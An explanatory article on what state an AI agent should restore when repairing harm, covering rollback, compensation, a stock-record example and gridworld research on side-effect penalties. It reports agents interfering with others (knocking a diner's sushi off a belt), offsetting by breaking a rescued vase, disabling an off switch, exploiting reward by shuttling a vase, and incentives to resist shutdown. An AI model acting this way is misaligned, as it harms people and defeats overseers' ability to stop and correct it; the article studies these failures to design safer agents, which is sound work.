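# Choosing the reference state when an AI agent tries to undo harm

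## What a reference state is, and five candidates for it

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out, for instance by editing files, running commands or changing database entries. When an agent makes a mistake, the agent or the person in charge of it may want to undo the damage. The *reference state* is the state of the affected system that the repair should bring about. Someone may have recorded this state earlier. If not, someone has to work out what it should be.

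*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and run for long periods, ranks rollback as the rarest capability in the field. Most of the surveyed systems give an agent no way to return to a known-good state after it takes an irreversible step because of a record that later proves corrupt. A system that can roll back still needs a rule for choosing which state to return to, and the obvious rule, "put it back as it was", has several meanings.

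### Snapshots, rollback and compensation

A *state* is the condition of a system at one moment. For an agent, it includes the files on its machine, the programs running there, and whatever the agent can change in other people's services, such as rows in a database or appointments in a calendar. A *snapshot*, or checkpoint, is a stored copy of a state that someone can restore later. *Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier recorded state or version. *Compensation* is a new action that counteracts an earlier one without erasing it. After a refund, for example, the bank statement shows both the original payment and the money returned.

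Rollback and compensation often work together. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. The agent's actions on its own machine run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Planarian can copy whole. A remote database belongs to someone else and may not support copying, so Planarian saves the old values of the rows the agent is about to change. During a rollback, it restores those values, starting with the latest change. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, makes compensation more visible by adding each compensating action to the history and keeping the original entries for audit.

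Compensation does not always restore the original state. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, gives the example of a traveller who cancels a trip. The system cancels the flights one by one, but the airline may owe only a partial refund, which would leave the traveller with less money than before they booked.

If the agent had made a single change and nobody else had touched anything, "as it was" would have one meaning. Guo and colleagues guarantee that the restored pieces fit together, but only on the assumption that other users leave alone the part of the remote service that the agent can see and change. Microsoft warns developers that when many copies of a program work on the same data at once, restoring the original state can overwrite changes made by the other copies.

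### A stock record with one wrong entry

A shop keeps a running count of one product. An AI agent records deliveries, returns and write-offs, and the till records sales. At 09:00, when the agent starts work, the recorded count is 100.

| Event | Booked by | Change | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery arrives | Agent, correctly | +20 | 120 |
| Customer buys | Till | −10 | 110 |
| Goods written off as damaged | Agent, wrongly | −30 | 80 |
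| Customer buys | Till | −5 | 75 |
| Customer returns goods | Agent, correctly | +2 | 77 |

No goods were damaged. Every other entry records a real movement of goods, so the shelves hold 100 + 20 − 10 − 5 + 2 = 107 units while the record shows 77. The agent notices its mistake and has to decide what number to aim for.

There are at least five candidates. Each is the opening 100 plus the entries we choose to keep.

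| Candidate | Delivery +20 | Sale −10 | Write-off −30 | Sale −5 | Return +2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | – | – | – | – | – | 100 |
| Snapshot just before the error | kept | kept | – | – | – | 110 |
| Inaction baseline | – | kept | – | kept | – | 85 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | kept | kept | kept | kept | – | 75 |
| Harm-removed state | kept | kept | – | kept | kept | 107 |

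Two of these rows include the word "baseline" because they come from research on side effects, which aims to stop an agent from disturbing its surroundings while it does its job. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which the agent receives r − β·d at each step, where r is the reward for its task, d is the distance between the actual state and a chosen baseline state, and β sets the weight of that distance. The starting state can also serve as a baseline. The scheme was designed to penalise side effects rather than repair harm, but an agent that loses reward for being far from its baseline has a reason to move back towards it, and agents have done so in experiments in small simulated worlds called gridworlds.

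The starting state, 100, is the easiest target to find because the agent doesn't have to judge which entry was wrong. But restoring it erases all of the morning's changes from the record, including the delivery, the return, and two sales that weren't the agent's to undo. Preventing or reversing other people's changes because they depart from the agent's baseline is called *interference*.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. It keeps both sales to customers, but it removes all of the agent's work, good and bad, and gives 85, which is 22 below what is on the shelves. An agent that steered towards 85 would be *offsetting*, which means counteracting the effects of its own earlier actions to return to its baseline. Here, one of those effects is a delivery that the agent booked correctly.

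The *stepwise inaction baseline* replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing. The last action was the return, so this baseline removes a correct entry and keeps the write-off. The result, 75, is further from the truth than the damaged record. The baseline was designed for penalizing each action when the agent takes it, not for repairing older mistakes, so this result isn't a flaw in the original design.

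A snapshot from just before the write-off gives 110. This choice is attractive when the time of the error is known, because it keeps everything up to that moment, but it loses the later sale of 5 and return of 2. The result happens to be only 3 too high, because the two lost entries partly cancel. If the second customer had bought 60 units, the snapshot would overstate the stock by 58.

The *harm-removed state* is the state that would now exist if the harmful act had not happened but everything else had. Removing the write-off and keeping the other four entries gives 107. This is the only candidate that matches the stock on the shelves, for reasons specific to this example. The shop wants its record to track the goods, and every entry except the write-off recorded goods that moved.

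It also matters when the agent catches its error. Immediately after the write-off, the snapshot, the stepwise inaction baseline and the harm-removed state were all 110, so the agent could have used any of them. After the sale of 5, the snapshot was still 110, but the other two were 105. The booked return then changed the stepwise inaction baseline to 75 and the harm-removed state to 107.

### What makes 107 easy to compute

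The agent can reach 107 without reconstructing the morning. It can book a correction of +30, which is compensation, or roll back to 110 and re-enter the later sale and return. The reference state is the same either way. Both routes work because stock movements are additions, so the write-off changed the total by exactly −30 whatever came before or after it, and the agent can remove that change without altering the others. On a whole computer, where later programs have read and used what a bad action wrote, working out the harm-removed state takes much more complex methods.

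This arithmetic no longer works if the count sits in one cell of a shared spreadsheet and each party types in a new total. Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, tried the undo command in six collaborative programs, including Google Sheets, Excel Online and Figma. Five of them use *local undo*, which returns a shared value to what it was before the same user's last change. An agent that pressed undo twice in one of these five would move the cell from 77 to 75 and then from 75 to 110. The second step cancels the write-off but also erases the sale of 5, which the agent did not enter. The sixth program, Miro, blocks undo once somebody else has changed the same item.

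The alternative is *global undo*, which reverses the most recent change by anyone. Stewen and Kleppmann argue against it because people often do not know what other users have just done. A person who presses undo may see nothing happen, while a colleague's work disappears from another page.

### The customer who left

So far, only the record is wrong. Suppose that after the return a customer asks for 90 units. The record shows 77, so the shop refuses, although 107 units are on the shelves. Without the error, the shop would have made the sale and had 17 units left.

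Neither number now works for every purpose. The agent should not enter 17, because the goods are still there. But 107 no longer describes the world without the error, because it removes the write-off and holds everything else fixed, including a refusal that happened only because of the write-off. The history has no entry for the missing sale, so no selection of entries can bring it back. If the shop wants to make good that loss, it has to do something new, such as calling the customer.

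International lawyers have disagreed over the same choice. The International Law Commission (1993), the United Nations body that drafts rules for states, had to define restitution, a state's duty to put things back after breaking the law. Some authorities took restitution to mean re-establishing the situation before the wrongful act, while others took it to mean the situation that would exist if the act had never happened. The Commission chose the situation before the act, reasoning that people can establish it as a matter of fact, with "no theoretical reconstruction" of a world without the wrong. It dealt with profits lost in the meantime separately, under compensation, which in law means payment.

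That division suits the case of the customer who left, since the agent can correct the count and then deal with the lost sale separately. It does not justify restoring the count to 110. The Commission's examples of restitution include ships, documents, works of art and people in detention, and for a single object the earlier situation is a reasonable target. But the earlier value of a stock count goes out of date with the next sale.

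### Three separate questions

The state people want depends on what the restoration is for. The shop wants a record that matches the stock on its shelves. An agent that tries another plan after one fails may want the failed attempt to leave no trace, and an ordinary snapshot is right for that if nobody else has touched the environment. Guo and colleagues built Planarian partly for this use. An auditor explaining the refused order needs to see the 77.

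A snapshot shows only what the record held at some moment, and the record may already have been wrong. If the delivery van had brought 18 units and the agent had booked 20, the snapshot at 110 and the harm-removed state at 107 would both be 2 too high, and only a count of the shelves would reveal it. Engineers call the most recent snapshot or version that passed whatever check they use the *last known good*. *Data Integrity* (McBride, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST on recovering from ransomware and similar events, has the goal of returning to a last known good configuration. It lists finding the correct backup version as a separate goal, which is sensible because the newest backup may contain the malicious code.

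For agents, the check has to cover more than damaged files. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a snapshot can be technically consistent and still contain a document that failed its review, or a plan whose assumptions no longer hold. The paper therefore scores the choice of snapshot separately from what the agent does next. An agent that restores a version its own rules had excluded has chosen wrongly, even if it then repairs that version and finishes the task.

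*Can anyone reach the state without new damage?* *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The customer who left acted on the 77, so exact restoration is impossible in that version of the story, however good the backups are.

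An undo can meet the requirements for the agent's own change and still erase someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit in several ways. Restoring the saved file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in all four. When both writers had changed the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict unresolved. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row, so a check that compared the result with the starting state would have passed despite the loss. These were small staged tests in which one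 writer acted after another, so they are little evidence of how often such losses occur.

A cautious undo can leave the harm in place. In another of their tests, the undo command ran only if the row had not changed since the agent's edit. In the stock example, the record would show 77 instead of the 80 left by the agent's write-off, so the command would not run. The later sale and return would be preserved, but the 30 units would still be missing.

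Delay makes the damage harder to avoid. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews attempts to build AI that changes little in the world. Naiff and Goel accept that some undoing is welcome, such as a robot closing the door it opened on its way to fetch groceries. They are much warier of reversing old changes, because other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. If the shop's buyer had seen the 77 and ordered 30 more units, correcting the record to 107 would still be right, but it would not cancel the order.

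## Gridworld experiments that compare three baselines

In the stock example, the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines gave three different counts, and none matched what was on the shelves. Researchers have compared the same baselines in *reinforcement learning*, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Such an agent ignores whatever the reward leaves out. If it earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, it walks through the vase. Designers cannot list every object that should stay intact, so some subtract a general penalty for changing the world. They must then choose a baseline state to compare the world with, and the experiments show that a poor choice can lead an agent to do damage it would otherwise have avoided.

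### The penalty and its parts

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent this total reward at each time step t:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

As before, r is the task reward, d is the distance from the baseline state and β is the weight of the penalty on that distance. The action aₜ takes the agent from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same time step. A well-chosen β makes the penalty small enough that the agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that it won't walk through a vase to save a few steps.

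Designers choose the baseline and the distance measure separately. The simplest measure in the study is *unreachability*, which expresses how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. It equals 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. R(x; y) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route it can take, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is 1, the undiscounted case, R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y. When γ is below 1, longer routes give a lower R.

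This measure hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent has no way back, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues devised *relative reachability* to fix that:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state x, the formula compares how easily the agent could reach x from the baseline state and from the actual state. If x is harder to reach from the actual state, the difference counts as a loss; otherwise the loss is zero. The formula then averages the losses over all states.

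In an example without discounting, a room with two vases has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the intact room. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, so it has lost half the states and the deviation from the intact room is 1/2. If it also breaks the second vase, it has lost three of the four states and the deviation rises to 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

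*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility*, a measure based on goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of extra reward functions, which may be random, and the measure is the average change in how much of each reward the agent could still collect. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the goal its designers failed to write down.

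Relative reachability and attainable utility each come in two versions. The *truncated* version counts only losses compared with the baseline, as in the formula above, while the *absolute* version also counts gains. Some of the results depend on which version is used.

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines and three measures, with and without discounting and in both versions, except undiscounted attainable utility, whose values did not converge. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each pair of state and action and gradually improves those estimates. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs, each with a different random seed.

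They also kept a performance score that the agent never saw, scaled so that 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is the behaviour they feared. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A result of 0 therefore means none of the eight values produced good behaviour. A perfect simulator computed what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so a bad estimate of the baseline cannot explain a failure.

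### A diner's food on a conveyor belt

The first test is set in a sushi restaurant. A dish sits on a conveyor belt that moves one square after each action, and a hungry person at the end of the belt will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. One route to the goal leaves the dish alone and another knocks it off the belt, and both take the same number of steps.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it left the dish alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the score fell to 0 because the agent took the diner's food off the belt. The starting state contains the dish, so once the person eats it, the agent is penalized for no longer being able to reach any state that contains it. Removing the dish from the belt avoids this penalty. The detour doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so even a small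 β is enough to make it remove the dish.

This is interference, and here the penalty caused it. The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines both gave near-perfect scores because the person eats the sushi in those baselines too.

With unreachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent also did not interfere with the diner, but only because the penalty had no influence on its choices. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at 1 throughout.

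### A vase that the agent rescues and then breaks

In the second test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and leave it off. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

Under the inaction baseline, several penalties reduced the agent's score to 0. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be broken. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so each further step with the vase intact counts as a deviation and is penalized. By putting the vase back, the agent avoids further penalties and keeps the reward. This behavior, called offsetting, occurs because the baseline excludes everything the agent did, including its assigned task.

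The starting-state baseline worked well here because the vase was intact at the start, although it had failed with the sushi. The inaction baseline failed with the vase after passing with the sushi.

Undiscounted unreachability and the truncated version of undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. Both penalize the agent only for states it can no longer reach. An agent holding an intact vase can still break it later, so it incurs no penalty and has nothing to offset. With discounting, the agent incurs a small penalty because the broken vase is a few steps away, and this is enough to bring offsetting back. The absolute version also brings it back, because it penalizes gains and the intact vase gives the agent options that the baseline lacks. The truncated version of discounted attainable utility avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna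 and colleagues attribute to a failure to converge.

The escape has a cost. A penalty that ignores everything reversible also ignores any mess that someone could clean up with effort.

A third test shows that the distance measure can fail regardless of the baseline. A box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box recoverable. Relative reachability and attainable utility led to the longer route under all three baselines. Unreachability scored 0 under all three because either push leaves the agent on the other side of the box, unable to restore the exact earlier arrangement, so both pushes receive the maximum penalty.

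### Charging for one action at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove offsetting. When the agent lifts the vase, the result is compared with a world in which it left the vase on the belt for that one step. The agent is penalized for the difference once, when it earns the reward. The next comparison starts from a world where the vase is already safe, so the agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing and can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back. In the vase test, every penalty with this baseline performed well.

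But comparing states at a single moment misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt, and the vase will break two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline state. By the time it breaks, the baseline starts from a state in which the vase is already on the belt, so the vase breaks there too and the agent never receives a penalty.

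*Inaction rollouts* repair this. After each action, a simulator runs two futures in which the agent does nothing more: one starts from the actual state, the other from the baseline state. In the first future the vase on the belt breaks, and in the other it does not, so the penalty falls on the action that caused the damage. To combine the moments in each future, Krakovna and colleagues compute

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(sₖ)

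where sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s. Vₓ is whatever the distance measure values, such as the reachability of a state x. The weights add up to 1 and shrink with time, so later effects count for less but never drop out. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterwards.

Turner and colleagues give an example that shows the size of the gap. An agent will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the extra reward function gives 1 for every step it stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249 because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Disabling the switch therefore gets a penalty of 1 under a one-step comparison, but 250 under a comparison with actually being shut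 down.

### Five tests with attainable utility

Turner and colleagues ran their own comparison on five small gridworlds. In each, they watched for one side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner,
- bumping into a person who paces back and forth,
- disabling an off switch,
- putting a rescued vase back on its belt,
- stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

In the off-switch world, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so it passes the test if it leaves the switch alone and does not finish the task.

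The table below gives the results for attainable utility with each baseline and for an agent with no penalty. The penalty sums the change in attainable reward over 30 random reward functions and scales it to the agent's situation. The agent with no penalty and one that compared only single steps learned by trial and error. The others planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world.

| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
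|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Stepwise inaction, single steps only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

The vase and pallet columns match what Krakovna and colleagues found with the sushi and the vase. The agent with no penalty passes both tests, so a badly chosen baseline caused those two failures. The penalty helps in the crate and pacing-person tests, where any of the three baselines works.

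The evidence on the off switch is less settled. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled the switch. When Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties in an off-switch world from the same research, none of the agents with the starting-state baseline disabled it. They suggest this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, agents with truncated penalties disabled the switch, but those with absolute penalties did not. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumes a world without chance events. The off-switch result therefore seems to depend on how the researchers build the agent and measure deviation, whereas interference and offsetting appeared in both sets of experiments.

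Both groups designed their worlds to provoke a specific failure. The results show that a baseline can create a bad incentive and how it does so, but not how often this would happen in a world that wasn't designed to provoke it.

The method also has requirements that few real settings meet. Relative reachability in its exact form needs the reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible to compute when the environment is a small grid but not when it is an ordinary computer. The inaction baselines need a simulator that can replay the world without the agent, and someone has to know which action counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the baseline contains a wrecked car and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

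Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same point about any task that needs continuous control. The inaction baseline is also unsafe if the agent took over a car that was already moving. They suggest replacing "do nothing" with a policy that experts know to be safe, but acknowledge that writing one takes time and isn't always possible. They also call for a new baseline, partly because the stepwise one removes offsetting even where people would want it.

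### Larger and less predictable worlds

The *SafeLife* test environment puts an agent on a 26-by-26 grid where patterns of cells live, die and spread by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent builds or removes certain patterns and should leave others intact. Some levels contain spawners, which produce new living cells at random.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) trained agents with a starting-state penalty because this penalty needs no simulation of the world. The agent was penalized for each cell that differed from its starting value and recovered the penalty if it reset the cell, so it was in effect rewarded directly for restoring the past. On levels where nothing moved by itself, a moderate penalty gave a reasonable balance between the task and safety, though safety remained poor. The agents did much worse on levels with spawners, where they would destroy a spawner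 rather than let it fill an empty region with new cells. This repeats the sushi result in a much larger world, with a neural network instead of a table.

In such a world, two runs in which the agent does nothing can end in quite different patterns, so the inaction baseline doesn't provide a single state to compare with. To score finished runs, Wainwright and Eckersley therefore sampled 1,000 states from a run without the agent and 1,000 from the end of the agent's run, and compared the average density of cells. They thought this required too much computation to use in training, and called the choice of a training baseline "very much an unsolved problem".

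*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested an attainable-utility penalty in SafeLife. At each step, the penalty compared the agent's action with doing nothing. The paper also tested a simpler penalty on distance from the initial state. On two of the three levels without spawners, the simpler penalty prevented more side effects, but its agents collected less task reward. With spawners, its agents wandered and usually earned no reward, while the attainable-utility agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty.

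That result supports comparing actions with inaction when the world changes by itself. However, it does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two penalties also measured distance differently. One counted changed cells, and the other used a learned estimate of attainable reward.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the three-way comparison in larger simulated worlds or with language-model agents. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) still cites work from 2017 to 2020 when it describes penalties with a no-action baseline. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, use the stepwise baseline in a new gridworld, where an agent must decide whether to smash a vat to free a trapped person. They repeat the arguments against the other two baselines but do not test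 them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the attainable-utility idea to language-model agents by comparing each proposed action with one fixed cautious action, such as deferring.

Tests of language-model agents use reference states mostly to score what an agent has done. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) copies the state of a simulated office service, such as a calendar or a messaging system, before and after each of 224 tasks. Apart from fields such as timestamps, any change that the task did not call for counts as a side effect, and the agent fails. This starting-state baseline works because each run has its own isolated copy of the service, which only the agent changes. In a live calendar, the same comparison would count every meeting a colleague moved as the agent's side effect.

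Other researchers avoid choosing a baseline state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines damage as any change outside a list of changes the user has authorised. Of 2,211 runs with 11 language models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change. The test checks only what the agent wrote, so a colleague's edits cannot distort the score, but someone has to list the permissions for every task in advance. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) instead penalises only favours between agents that damage an absent team's work. Among favours the researchers set up as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, though the agents also granted fewer favours.

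In this newer work, the method closest to the stepwise baseline comes from *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), which measures the effect of recovery steps. It stops a language-model agent partway through a task and continues from exactly the same state twice, once with a recovery step and once without. The recovery counts as a rescue if the task succeeds only with the step, and as harm if the task succeeds only without it. Counting every success after a recovery step would overstate the step's benefit, because many agents would have finished the task anyway.

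## The open door: when an agent should undo its own effects

In the gridworld with the vase on a belt, offsetting was a fault because the agent undid what its designers wanted done. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a case in which an agent should undo its own effects. The agent has to go to the store, and it must open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, wind will blow in and knock over a vase. Once outside, the agent can continue to the store or take an extra step to close the door first.

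### Counting the vase as 10

The paper's example has no numbers, but simple ones help show how the baselines differ. Here, a broken vase counts as 10, each change is penalized once, and discounting and the agent's own position are ignored.

The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house, so the door is shut and the vase is whole. If the agent walks off and leaves the door open, the vase breaks and the penalty is 10. If it closes the door, the penalty is 0.

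By contrast, the penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, even with rollouts that predict delayed damage. When the agent opens the door, a simulator compares a future with the door open, where the vase breaks, to one with the door shut, where it doesn't. The agent immediately receives a penalty of 10. The next comparison starts with the door already open, so the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Walking on to the store leads to the same broken vase and adds no penalty. Closing the door saves the vase but doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. If the measure counts all change, closing the door adds another penalty of 10, because the vase would have broken by default.

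| Penalty | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 10 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise inaction, counting all change | 10 | 20 |

In the middle row the agent has no preference, so it walks on to avoid the extra step. In the bottom row it has a reason to leave the door open. Krakovna has described the problem both ways. In the paper, the stepwise agent has no incentive to close the door. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, she said the stepwise baseline would penalize closing it.

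If the measure counted gains as negative penalties, closing the door would cancel the penalty of 10. But the measure would also reward the agent for taking the diner's sushi off the belt, since an uneaten dish leaves the agent with options it would otherwise lose. These are untested deductions from the formula, because the 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues covered only measures that ignore gains or penalize them.

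Krakovna's LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version of the example. An agent has to drive along a straight road. Once it accelerates, doing nothing keeps the car moving at the same speed toward a red light and a pedestrian. The stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. After that, running the light and hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

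Tong and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly because it guarantees that an agent receives no penalty for not acting, but that guarantee causes the problem in the open door example.

### Undoing a means and undoing a purpose

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. Krakovna and her co-authors distinguish them by whether the effect is part of the task, and Lindner and colleagues generalize the distinction. People want an agent to undo something that was only a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not a consequence of completing the task, such as the vase being unbroken. Such consequences are often why someone set the task, yet designers tend to reward only the moment of completion. The agent then gets no reward for the consequences, while the penalty still counts them as changes.

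The distinction is hard to apply to larger tasks. AXRP interviewer Daniel Filan asked Krakovna about an AI system that finds a cure for cancer. The patients live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, so the world differs from one without the system. They also discussed an agent that builds a nuclear power plant and should clean up the resulting pollution. Krakovna thought that separating wanted effects from side effects might require information about human preferences, and said of the baseline, "I don't have a good answer for what is the right choice."

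The distinction between means and purpose also doesn't settle what an agent should do about its mistakes. In the stock example, the agent wrote off 30 undamaged units, which was neither a means to its task nor the purpose of it. The agent should reverse that entry because it was false, and it can only know that by comparing the record with the goods.

### Rewarding every state in which the task is done

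Krakovna and her co-authors suggest keeping the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door, and changing the task reward so that the agent has no reason to put the vase back on the belt. The agent would receive a reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt.

Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step on which the vase is intact. If it gets a single reward of 50 for the rescue, it keeps that reward whatever happens next, so putting the vase back avoids further penalties without losing any reward. If it instead gets a reward of 3 for each step on which the vase is intact, putting the vase back avoids a penalty of 1 per step but loses a reward of 3. The reward covers what the agent should do, and the penalty covers what it should avoid.

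Krakovna also told AXRP that the original reward was badly designed. In an early version of that gridworld, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward. The researchers stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections, including that the states that follow completion can have harmful side effects of their own, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent seek those states despite those effects. If the agent could keep the vase safe only by jamming the restaurant's belt, and jamming carried a further penalty of 1.5 per step, the reward of 3 would still make it worthwhile.

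Their next objection is that many tasks have no state that marks them as done. For example, an agent that books stock movements all morning earns its reward bit by bit. Finally, an agent that goes on collecting reward after finishing its task has a new reason to prevent people from switching it off. This last objection seems the most serious for an agent that can do damage, because people often need to stop the agent before they can repair anything.

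Krakovna offers another solution for tasks that rarely give reward. Each time the agent receives a task reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state, and the simulator works out what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. This handles both examples. After the agent rescues the vase, the new baseline contains an intact vase, so there is nothing to offset. On the shopping trip, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the store, so the baseline still has the door closed while the agent is standing outside the house. In the interview, though, she called the idea "a bit hacky".

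The fresh-start rule itself makes repair harder. Suppose the stock agent earned a reward for each entry it booked correctly. The customer's return would then start a new baseline at 77, and the agent would treat the wrongful write-off as part of the normal state.

The same post lists a practical drawback of the inaction baseline. It depends on how many steps have passed since the agent began, whereas the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. This makes it harder to use with standard learning methods, which assume that the present state contains everything relevant. Vika suggests drawing one state at random from the simulated future without the agent, or calculating a single penalty at the start.

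### Keeping later tasks possible

The main proposal in the 2020 paper starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. A broken vase, for example, can't hold flowers for a dinner party. The *future-task approach* therefore gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out other tasks. Nobody knows in advance which tasks those will be, so the method treats every possible state as an equally likely goal. As with reachability, getting to a goal in n steps is worth γⁿ.

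On its own, this bonus brings back interference, because food that someone eats is no longer available for future tasks. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the state the world would be in had the real agent done nothing. The real agent's bonus for a goal is

γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the real agent needs and n′ is the number the reference agent needs. The slower of the two determines the value. If the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never complete a task that involves it. The bonus for that task is 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the food. At the open door, the reference agent is still in a house with an intact vase. With γ at 0.9 and a vase task that takes both agents three steps, the real agent keeps a bonus of 0.73 if it closes the door and gets 0 if the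 vase breaks.

Krakovna and colleagues also use this set-up to define interference exactly. The bonus gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, the agent could do better by departing from its default course. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in a world without chance, where it gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

In the gridworld tests, an agent without the reference comparison took the sushi in every episode, and one with an exact version of the comparison never did. When a neural network estimated the bonus, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode. In the hardest puzzle, the network-based agent caused about one side effect, compared with three for an agent without a bonus. None of these worlds contained the open door, so only the argument supports preferring the inaction baseline to the stepwise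 one.

Chance events cause further problems. Suppose a person walks through the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone when they are going to knock it over, and should avoid breaking the vase when they aren't. An average over both futures can't express this, so the agent needs to know which future was actually going to happen. In a simulator, the designer can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do so elsewhere. For past damage, a log can sometimes replace the replay. The shop doesn't need to guess which customers would have come, because the till recorded those who did.

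### When doing nothing causes a crash

If the agent on the winding road had done nothing, the car would have crashed and the coffee would have spilled anyway, so the agent received no penalty for spilling it. The same baseline can also penalize good driving. An agent that steers safely round a bend avoids the crash in the baseline, and a measure that counts all change penalizes it for that difference.

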